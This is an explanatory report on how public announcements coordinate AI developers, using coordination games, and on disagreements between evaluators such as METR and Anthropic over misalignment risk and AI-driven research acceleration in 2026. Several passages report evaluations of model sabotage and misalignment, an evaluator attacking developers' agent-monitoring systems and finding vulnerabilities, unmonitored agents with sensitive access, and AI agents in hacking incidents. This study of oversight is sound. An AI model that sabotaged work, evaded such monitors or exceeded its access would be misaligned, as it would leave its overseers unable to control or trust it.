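# Public signals and collective action when AI evaluators disagree

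## What does it mean for a public announcement to coordinate people?

AI evaluators are people and organisations that assess the capabilities, behaviour or safeguards of AI systems and report what they find. Some work inside the companies that build the systems. Others are independent groups, government institutes or bodies that rate companies on safety. When an evaluator publishes a warning, readers learn about the system, and each reader also knows that everyone else has seen the same warning. This shared knowledge matters a good deal if the right action depends on what others do.

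The leading AI developers described themselves as being in roughly that position during 2026. At Davos in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he answered "I think so" (Transformer, *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*). In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to slow or pause. It thought that one developer pausing alone would mainly change who was in the lead (CNA, *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development*). In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. In September, the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

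Suppose an evaluator announces that a model has crossed a danger line, a level of capability or misbehaviour at which developers ought to respond. For example, the model can carry out AI research projects without human help. Every developer reads the announcement. None has slowed down yet, but each would if it were confident that enough of the others would too.

A collective response here is any measure that is worth more to each participant when others take it too: pausing development, slowing it, accepting shared limits on what AI systems may do, or submitting to regulation that binds everyone. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has ranked international agreements of this sort by difficulty, from a ban on uses such as making biological weapons up to a "speed limit" on self-improving AI. DT Next's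 *Slowdown feasibility* reports that he ranks a full pause as the hardest.

### A game with two stable outcomes

Game theorists call this a coordination game. An action is worthwhile only if enough others take it too, so "all act" and "none act" can both be stable. The smallest example has two players. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) uses one about investors, taken from the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. In the version below, the players are developers and "act" means joining the response. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

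| | B acts | B does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| **A does not act** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

The Greek letter θ (theta) is the state, the unknown fact that the evaluations are about. Here it measures how much the response, a slowdown, is worth to a developer after subtracting the costs. The more dangerous the systems are, the more a slowdown is worth and the higher θ is. A developer that slows down alone gets 1 less than it would if its rival also slowed down, because the rival continues and takes the lead.

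Put θ at 0.6. If B slows down, A gets 0.6 by slowing too and 0 by carrying on, so A slows. If B carries on, A gets −0.4 by slowing and 0 by carrying on, so A carries on. B's reasoning is the same. Both acting is therefore an equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only his own. Neither acting is an equilibrium as well. (Two developers that each withhold a model after a failed safety test are in equilibrium if neither would profit from releasing while the other waits.)

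This holds for every θ between 0 and 1, where the danger is serious enough to justify a joint response but not a lone one. Outside that range, a developer's best choice doesn't depend on what its rival does. At θ = 1.2, a developer gains 0.2 even if it slows down alone, so it slows either way. An evaluator who could prove that θ was 1.2 would therefore not need to coordinate the developers. At θ = −0.1, a developer loses even if both slow down, so neither will.

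In that middle range, the same facts can support either a good outcome or a bad one. Anand and König (2026), in *Multiple equilibria?*, point out that many models of bank runs and currency crises have this feature. Such models can easily represent fragility, since a sound bank can slip from one outcome to the other, but they are hard to use for policy because the facts alone do not determine what will happen. Yildiz, in the MIT lecture notes *Global Games*, lists electoral competition and economic development as other areas where economists have explained different outcomes in similar circumstances this way.

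Two of the table's assumptions are open to challenge when the players are AI developers. The first is that a developer whose rival has slowed earns 0.6 by slowing too and nothing by racing ahead. A company that carries on while its competitors hold back might expect to win quite a lot. Transformer's reporter described the executives at Davos as being in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by carrying on even if the other side stops. The table's payoffs rule that out. The second assumption is that both developers have the same θ.

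There are two outcomes because the actions are strategic complements, meaning that one player's acting makes acting more attractive to the other. In the table, the gain from acting rises from θ − 1 when the rival stays out to θ when it joins. Access for outside evaluators may be an example. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting them work inside the company much as employees do, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow, as the Los Angeles Times reported. That sequence is consistent with complements, though OpenAI might have wanted to do it anyway. With strategic substitutes, one player's acting makes acting less attractive to others. If one institute has already tested a model thoroughly for help with biological weapons, a second institute has less reason to spend money on the same test.

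The same reasoning applies with more than two players. In Morris and Shin's version for a large population, acting yields θ − 1 + *l*, where *l* is the share of the others who act. The higher θ is, the smaller the share needed to make acting worthwhile. If θ is 0.6, a developer gains from slowing only if more than 40 per cent of the others also slow; if θ is 0.9, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

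### How sure of the others one has to be

A developer rarely knows what its rival will do. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the rival's acting. Acting pays θ, less 1 if the rival stays out, so on average

expected gain from acting = θ − (1 − *p*) = θ + *p* − 1.

Acting is worthwhile when *p* is greater than 1 − θ. The table below works this out for a few values.

| θ | Payoff if both act | Payoff if one acts alone | *p* must exceed |
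|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

At θ = 0.2 both developers would be better off slowing together than carrying on, but each would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that the other would slow. Game theorists call the safer equilibrium, in this sense, risk-dominant. In a symmetric two-player game like this one, it is the equilibrium whose action is the best choice for a player who thinks the other equally likely to act or not. When *p* is one half, the expected gain from acting is θ − ½, so acting is risk-dominant when θ is above ½ and not acting is risk-dominant when θ is below it. For example, publishing failed safety tests is risk-dominant for two developers if each would publish given a 50 per cent chance that the other will.

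The risk-dominant outcome can differ from the one that is best for the players. When θ is between 0 and ½, both players would prefer that they both act, but waiting is the safer choice. If a warning convinces every developer that θ is 0.3, they will all believe that a joint slowdown would benefit them all, but each will still have a sound reason to wait.

### Signals

So far the players have known θ. In practice they have only evidence about it. The theory represents a piece of evidence as a signal, which is the true value plus an error. If θ is 0.6 and a test overstates it by 0.1, the signal is 0.7.

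A private signal is seen by only one actor, such as a developer's unpublished test results on its own model. A public signal is seen by everyone, and everyone knows that the others see it, such as an evaluator's report on the front pages. If the evaluator instead sent the same report to each developer in a confidential letter, and none of them knew that the others had received one, they would all have the same information, but the report would not be a public signal. Morris and Shin give the example of important traders, who sometimes brief the market in conference calls with hundreds of participants. They argue that these calls move the market more than separate conversations with the same content would, because each listener knows that the others are listening.

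Signals differ in precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. For a signal that is right on average, the variance is the average squared error. An error with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a variance of 0.04 and a precision of 25. Halving the standard deviation raises the precision to 100. An evaluator who runs a model on 400 comparable tasks instead of 100 gets about four times the precision if the errors on the tasks are independent. Precision is usually written as α for the public signal and β for the private one.

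Most of these models also assume that the people who receive the signals have a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Two developers with a common prior may disagree about whether a model is dangerous because one of them has seen an extra test, but they must agree once they have pooled all their results. This assumption is convenient, but it is a strong one to make about people who have been arguing about AI risk for years.

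### The two jobs of an announcement

An announcement can change either of the first two terms in the expected gain, θ + *p* − 1. It can change a developer's estimate of θ by informing people about the state. It can also change *p* by informing people about what others will expect and are therefore likely to do.

Suppose each developer estimates θ at 0.6 and puts the probability *p* that its rival will slow down at 0.2. The expected gain from slowing down is 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.2, so neither does. The evaluator then confidentially sends each of them a finding that raises its estimate of θ to 0.7. The gain rises to −0.1. Both now think the danger is greater, but both still wait, and neither knows that the other's estimate has changed. If the evaluator had published the finding instead, each would know that its rival had also seen it and was also wondering how the other would respond. If that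 raises *p* to 0.5, the gain becomes 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2 and both slow down.

The 0.5 in this example is an assumption, and the result depends mostly on it. The formula doesn't determine how far publication should raise *p*, since B's decision depends on what B expects of A, which depends on what A expects of B. One purpose of global games, the coordination games in which each actor sees the state with a small private error, is to derive that number.

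A public announcement can also discourage a response. If the evaluator announces that the model is well short of the danger line, a developer with private doubts will lower its estimate of θ somewhat and may lower *p* a lot, because it now expects everyone else to relax.

There are signs of the second job outside the theory. Morris and Shin mention central bankers who set off large movements in financial markets by stating the obvious. They also cite the economist Michael Chwe, who studied advertising during the Super Bowl, where the price per viewer is unusually high. He found that the advertisers who pay the premium for large audiences tend to sell things that are worth more when other people buy them too, such as the Apple Macintosh in its day. Morris and Shin call the test indirect, but it fits the idea that these companies are paying for each viewer to know that the others are watching.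 John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Others in the industry hardly needed to be told how fast AI was moving, but he wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" of a possible need for coordination, meaning that everyone knows of it, knows that everyone knows of it, and so on.

### A signal with nothing in it

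An announcement can coordinate people without telling them anything new about AI. Suppose θ is 0.6 and both developers know it. They both see the result of a coin toss that has nothing to do with AI, and each expects the other to slow down on heads and carry on after tails. On heads, a developer gets 0.6 by slowing down and 0 by carrying on. On tails, it gets 0 by carrying on and −0.4 by slowing down. Neither gains by departing from the rule, so following the coin is an equilibrium, with an average payoff of 0.3 for each developer.

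Economists call a signal like this a sunspot. *Sunspot Equilibrium* (Shell, 2015) describes the sunspots that Shell and David Cass introduced into economic theory as an "extrinsic randomizing device". Shell admits that the name was an unfair joke about William Stanley Jevons, the Victorian economist who blamed commercial crises on actual sunspots.

If each developer tosses its own coin in private, the effect disappears. A learns nothing from its own toss about what B will do, so *p* is the same after heads as after tails, and A has no reason to act differently in the two cases.

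The public coin also has limits. It cannot get anyone to slow down when θ is below 0, or to carry on when θ is above 1. When θ is between 0 and 1, it still doesn't compel anyone, because both developers ignoring the coin and carrying on is also an equilibrium. The developers must also interpret the coin the same way. If A slows down on heads and B slows down on tails, then every toss leaves one of them slowing down alone and losing 0.4, even though both saw the same result.

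### Four things people call disagreement

An evaluator's report is more useful than a coin flip because it carries information about θ, but developers seldom have just one report. If one evaluator raises the alarm about a model and another plays down the risk, a developer has to decide what to believe and then guess how its rivals will interpret the same two reports. How hard that is depends on what the evaluators disagree about.

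Evaluators may disagree because they have different measurements. For example, two evaluators might test whether a model can complete AI research projects by itself. One might find that it completes 40 per cent of them and the other 60 per cent, perhaps because the second gave it more time. Further testing can narrow a gap like this, or at least explain it.

Evaluators may also accept the same measurement but interpret it differently. Anthropic said in June that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May, CNA reported. One reader might take that as a sign that AI will soon design its own successors, while another might conclude that writing code was never the hard part of research. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* covered some of the sceptics. The evaluation group METR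 publishes a graph that many people use to follow AI progress. Nathan Witkin argued in Transformer that the graph is fatally flawed, though he and its admirers are looking at the same data.

People who agree on the number and on its meaning can still draw the danger line in different places. If a model completes 60 per cent of the research projects, an evaluator whose line is at 50 will announce that the model has crossed it, and one whose line is at 80 will not. More testing won't resolve this, because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic listed the conditions for starting a pause among the things developers would have to settle beforehand, along with what would end it and who would oversee it. The two-player table leaves out this difference because it gives both developers the same θ, whereas developers with different lines need different payoffs.

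The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* agreed on its text but on little else, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools for slowing down should take, but hoped they would stay limited in scope. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. Schulman wanted the companies to start voluntarily, before the government stepped in. Amodei regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would still object if everyone took part.

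In public argument, it is easy to confuse the reasons people disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Someone who says "The model is not dangerous yet" might be reporting a lower score, doubting what the score means or accepting more risk, and a competitor trying to predict the speaker's next move would want to know which. Disagreement about remedies can prevent coordination even when people agree about the danger. Two developers may both be convinced that a model has crossed the danger threshold, and each may be sure that the other is convinced. If one then stops training while the other keeps going and lobbies for a licensing law, the first has acted alone.

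## What do AI evaluators disagree about, and what has followed?

Most published evidence about the dangers of frontier AI systems, the most capable ones at a given time, comes from the companies that build them. These companies test their own models and publish the results in a document called a system card, released with each model. Anthropic also writes risk reports, in which it weighs its evidence and gives each kind of catastrophe a risk rating, such as "very low" or "low". It published a pilot report in October 2025 and full reports in February and August 2026.

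Outside evaluators mostly work with what developers agree to show them. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked who had tested o3 before release, OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Outsiders tested GPT-5 for, among other things, whether it could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments and attack computer systems. In April 2026 the newsletter Transformer criticized the governments' share of this work in an article headlined *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

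### Access, money and the right to redact

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its dealings with Anthropic provide the fullest public record of an outside evaluator disagreeing with a developer, so the terms it works under matter.

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations. It discloses in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to models and free tokens, the units developers use to meter model use. Donors cover its other costs, and in August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023, 12 of which it carried out in partnership with the developer. The other three were of Chinese models, which METR tested after release without the companies' involvement.

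METR's access grew a good deal in 2026. In February and March it assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. From 12 August to 29 October its staff studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what Anthropic provided: test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. The interviews left out some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

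The developer usually keeps the right to redact, so METR reserves the right to tell readers whether the company removed anything that mattered to the conclusions. For the exercise at four companies, METR could state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that no redacted information had been important, apart from exceptions it marked in the text. It could not give readers that assurance about Anthropic in November.

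Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators more permanent access, as their chief executives had promised in September. Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it reserved the right to redact confidential information and to ask for publication delays.

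### The same verdict for different reasons

Two evaluators can give the same answer and still disagree about something important, as in METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over the year from October 2025.

The pilot report dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer did not intend) might take on its own. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR read drafts with and without the redactions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the overall conclusion and thought the redactions were justified on balance.

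In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The versions were dated 11 February and 3 March, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later one. An exchange like this can settle some disagreements before most readers hear of them. METR also used evidence that Anthropic had not supplied, including its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete.

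The review of May 2026 was harsher. Anthropic had argued in February that there was very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, since METR was criticizing the argument for it. Such a review is therefore more useful for judging how far to trust the next report than for judging whether the model is dangerous.

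Anthropic then raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its August report. It kept automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests, as a security blogger noted on ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blogger also highlighted Anthropic's admission that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests, for chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's list of troubling disclosures, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, includes a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

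On 20 October METR published its review of the misalignment part. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

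Evaluators who report the same risk for different reasons can disagree widely once the model changes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires both a model capable of causing one and safeguards that fail to stop it. One evaluator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model is capable enough and a 2 per cent chance that the safeguards would fail. Another reverses the two figures. Each multiplies them and reports a risk of 1 per cent. The developer then trains a stronger model, and both evaluators become certain that it is capable enough. If their estimates for the safeguards stay the same, the first now reports a risk of 2 per cent and the second reports 50 per cent.

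METR and Anthropic agree about the models they looked at, but their agreement is a poor guide to how they will judge the next ones. This also makes the speed at which capabilities improve much more important, and METR's next report was about that speed.

### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

The question matters to Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold that METR's Ajeya Cotra calls "dramatic acceleration". Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones.

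According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe it had reached the threshold of working twice as fast as it would without AI. On 5 November METR published its estimate that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate.

METR's main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests into a single scale. Anthropic keeps its own version, which covers models it has not released. METR fitted one trend to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores since. The later trend was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was less precise than that interval, and it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or to 3.

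| Estimate | Published | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report | August 2026 | less than 2 |
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | before METR's report | about 1.7 |
| METR | 5 November 2026 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | after METR's report | about 1.4 |

METR had data that the Haiku card did not include. METR says its figure is higher than 1.7 because it counted models that Anthropic had not yet launched, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that there were three of these models and that Anthropic had finished training them between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who saw only the released models could reasonably have concluded that progress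 had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and then continued at its old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. More evidence can therefore settle this part of the dispute, provided that people can see it.

Ord objects to how the scores are interpreted. Mythos came out of a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually produce a one-off jump. He argues that the trend is only about 1.4 times as steep after allowing for this jump. His figure lies outside METR's confidence interval, but that interval only measures the uncertainty in fitting a particular kind of line to the scores, and Ord questions whether it is the right kind of line. His figure does fall within the wider range that METR gave as its overall judgement.

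Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but the part that Anthropic had not redacted. Rodriguez adds that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other tests and with some of the models left out, and nearly always got a figure of about two. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, expected to cast doubt on the finding but was convinced after checking what he could against public data.

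Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with rival companies' models instead of its own past ones. METR thinks this could mean that Anthropic was catching up, or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. The index also covers tasks that a computer can grade, such as a programming problem with a correct answer, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, mention METR's further caveat that Anthropic's earlier progress might have looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the change. METR's team did not fully agree on the answer.

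METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in research, though it stressed how uncertain this was. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

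### Two meanings of "twice as fast"

The 80 per cent figure matters for deciding whether Anthropic had crossed its line. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, regardless of what caused the change. In August, Anthropic was comparing its pace with what its pace would have been at that time without AI. The two comparisons can give different answers from the same data.

Set the old pace at 1 and take METR's round figure of 2 for the new one. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI then multiplies the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, and the company is short of the line. If the true acceleration is 3, at the top of METR's range, the pace without AI would be 1.4 and the multiple would be 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1, which is over it. (These sums ignore whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025. Counting it would raise both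 results.)

Anthropic and METR could therefore both have been right. The two or three months between their estimates could also account for some of the difference, since the quantity they were estimating was rising. Cotra, who had not worked on the investigation, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, did not contest METR's findings, and wrote on the day of publication that many of its conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed his reply in full. He said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", and promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy.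 Anthropic then conceded the point in a filing for its stock market listing. Rodriguez reports that the company now considers the line crossed, given the current pace and what it expects of its next models, and that it was still evaluating the implications.

The evaluators had moved from apparent disagreement to agreement within about three months. But anyone who had to decide what to do in September would have had to act while the evaluators still appeared to disagree, because an August report had put the figure below two and METR had not yet published its report.

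### Can evaluators be independent of the companies they evaluate?

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

This is a serious weakness because METR's answer to Ord depends on evidence that, unlike the test scores he disputed, nobody outside the two organisations can see. The company that benefits from a favourable report also decides whether to invite the evaluator, what to show it and what to cut. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who helped to collect the data and gave feedback on the analysis. METR believes they know more about measuring this acceleration than anyone else at the company, which is a good reason to work with them but also means that their view of the problem probably influenced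 METR's. An evaluator that depends on access has a reason not to offend the company that grants it, even if the company pays it nothing.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on two grounds. He said the details were commercially sensitive, and that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks METR worries about. People alarmed by METR's findings ought to share the second concern, but a company could use it to justify removing almost anything. Security is another reason for caution with secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

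METR's record is the best argument in its defence. In May it told Anthropic that the company had not made its case, and in October that the company's evidence was far from adequate. Its staff have spent weeks attacking the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and disclosed that they had found new vulnerabilities in both. In November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR released a finding that the press reported as an embarrassment to the company. A cynic can reply that news of unusually fast progress is hardly bad for a company about to sell shares. Still, METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, whatever Anthropic cut from the evidence, and to tell readers how much Anthropic had cut.

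Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them if the report could not have been released otherwise. He also endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the redacted material. Amodei himself has since proposed a law requiring tests by government agencies or by outside organisations that they license. If Congress passed it, developers would no longer decide whether an evaluation took place, though they might still argue about what the public could read.

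### Ratings that measure different things

Other organisations rate whole companies instead of individual models. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, assigns letter grades, while SaferAI, a French nonprofit, gives percentages. Both issued ratings in July 2025, so those editions are convenient to compare.

| Company | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
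|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

The institute and SaferAI agreed on the top two companies, and both rated the companies as not very good in absolute terms. But the institute rated Google DeepMind clearly ahead of Meta, while SaferAI rated Meta slightly ahead.

SaferAI and the institute could disagree without either being wrong about the facts. SaferAI rated the maturity of each company's risk management, meaning how it identifies and analyses risks, decides what to do about them and assigns responsibility. The institute also considered the harm that existing products were doing, the company's governance, how much it shared with the public and whether it had a plan for controlling systems smarter than people. A panel of experts graded the companies on this evidence, which included the companies'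 own survey answers. A company with a decent written framework and a poor record elsewhere will do better with SaferAI than with the institute.

Suppose a company scores 6 out of 10 for its framework and 2 for everything else, while a rival scores 4 for each. A rater who counts only frameworks ranks the company first, by 6 to 4. A rater who gives the framework a quarter of the weight ranks the rival first, by 4 to 3. The two raters would still disagree even if they had perfect information about both companies.

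Both raters support the demand that every company do better, so this kind of disagreement matters more for responses that depend on a ranking or a passing grade. For example, an investor who refuses to fund the worst performer has to decide whose list to use.

### The autumn of 2026

Several announcements about slowing down came close together that autumn. The people who made them were reading many of the same evaluations and may have been responding to those, so the timing alone does not show that each announcement caused the next.

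| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | METR starts its investigation at Anthropic |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes its risk report |
| 12 September | Amodei calls on the industry to slow down |
| 29 September | AI companies sign a White House accord |
| 20 October | METR reviews Anthropic's case on misalignment |
| 26 October | Anthropic discloses a training delay to investors |
| 5 November | METR publishes its estimate of the acceleration |
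| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the training delay |

Amodei's essay of 12 September urged developers to slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also called for common limits that autumn. The other big developers backed Amodei, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, The Indian Express reported. On 29 September companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In early December the White House said that six companies, including Nvidia, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Nvidia agreed to auditors even though Huang rejected a slowdown, so signing the accord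 is weak evidence that a company supports Amodei's call.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable.

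METR had published its alarming estimate 25 days earlier, but Anthropic had made at least the basic decision to delay before then, so the dates do not support the idea that the public warning produced the delay. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it had "recently" decided to delay training a new model for more than a month.

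METR might still have influenced it in private. Its staff had been discussing the data with Anthropic's researchers since August, and their questions may have changed some minds. But that would be the effect of an evaluation on the company being evaluated, which would not need a public announcement. Anthropic owned the data and could have reached the same conclusion alone. Publication meant that rivals, investors and officials also knew about the acceleration, and that Anthropic knew they knew. This may have affected the timing of the announcement, or the decision to add the 14-day rule and to ask Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

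Other explanations fit the same dates. The models had been improving quickly all year, and several companies' AI agents had been involved in hacking incidents, so Amodei, METR and the White House may all have been responding to the same events rather than to one another. Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares, and had a legal duty to tell investors beforehand about a delay that might reduce its revenue. It could afterwards present the same delay to the public as a safety measure. TechTrenches' blogger emphasizes this, and adds that no outsider saw the original training schedule or can check when training starts. He accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

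The share price is a poor guide to how costly the delay was. It rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors were not worried. But a major index provider was adding the company to its indexes that same day, so some funds had to buy the shares regardless of what Amodei had written.

People also disagreed about how much the delay achieved. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both may be right, since Amodei was considering what Anthropic gave up relative to its competitors, while the forecasters were estimating when anyone would reach a dangerous level.

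## Is restraint by AI developers a coordination problem?

A public warning can move developers from one outcome to another only if both outcomes are stable. The slowdown game with payoffs of θ and θ − 1 has two stable outcomes partly because a developer in it gains nothing by racing ahead of a rival that holds back. If racing ahead does bring a gain, the game may be a prisoner's dilemma, in which case common knowledge of the danger won't get anyone to slow down.

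### Two developers, two games

Suppose two developers each have a business worth 10. If one races while the other restrains itself, the racer takes 4 of the other's 10. Racing also risks a catastrophe that would wipe out both businesses. The risk is 20 per cent if one developer races and 40 per cent if both do. A lone racer therefore expects 0.8 × 14 = 11.2, and its rival expects 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. If both race, each expects 0.6 × 10 = 6.

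| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 4.8, 11.2 |
| **A races** | 11.2, 4.8 | 6, 6 |

Developer A gains 1.2 by racing, whether developer B restrains or races. B is in the same position, so they both race and get 6 each, although each would get 10 if both restrained. A warning that made A certain that B would restrain would not help, because A would still get 11.2 by racing and only 10 by restraining.

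Now make racing more dangerous, with a risk of 30 per cent from one racer and 50 per cent from two.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 4.2, 9.8 |
| **A races** | 9.8, 4.2 | 5, 5 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each developer now does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is restraint or racing. Compared with racing, A loses 0.8 if it restrains itself alone and gains 0.2 if B does the same, so restraint is worthwhile only if A is at least 80 per cent sure that B will restrain itself too. A public announcement could give A that confidence.

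The game therefore depends heavily on the size of the shared hazard. If the risk from two racers rose to 60 per cent, racing together would be worth 4, and restraint would be better whatever the rival did. A larger prize for leading favours racing. If a lone racer in the stag hunt took 5 from its rival instead of 4, its expected payoff would be 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

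Whether developers can detect a breach and respond to it also matters. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose B has a probability *d* of discovering A's secret racing in time to race too, which leaves both with 6. A's average payoff from cheating is then 11.2 − 5.2*d*. If *d* is above about 23 per cent, this is less than the 10 A gets from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint becomes stable, although mutual racing remains stable too.

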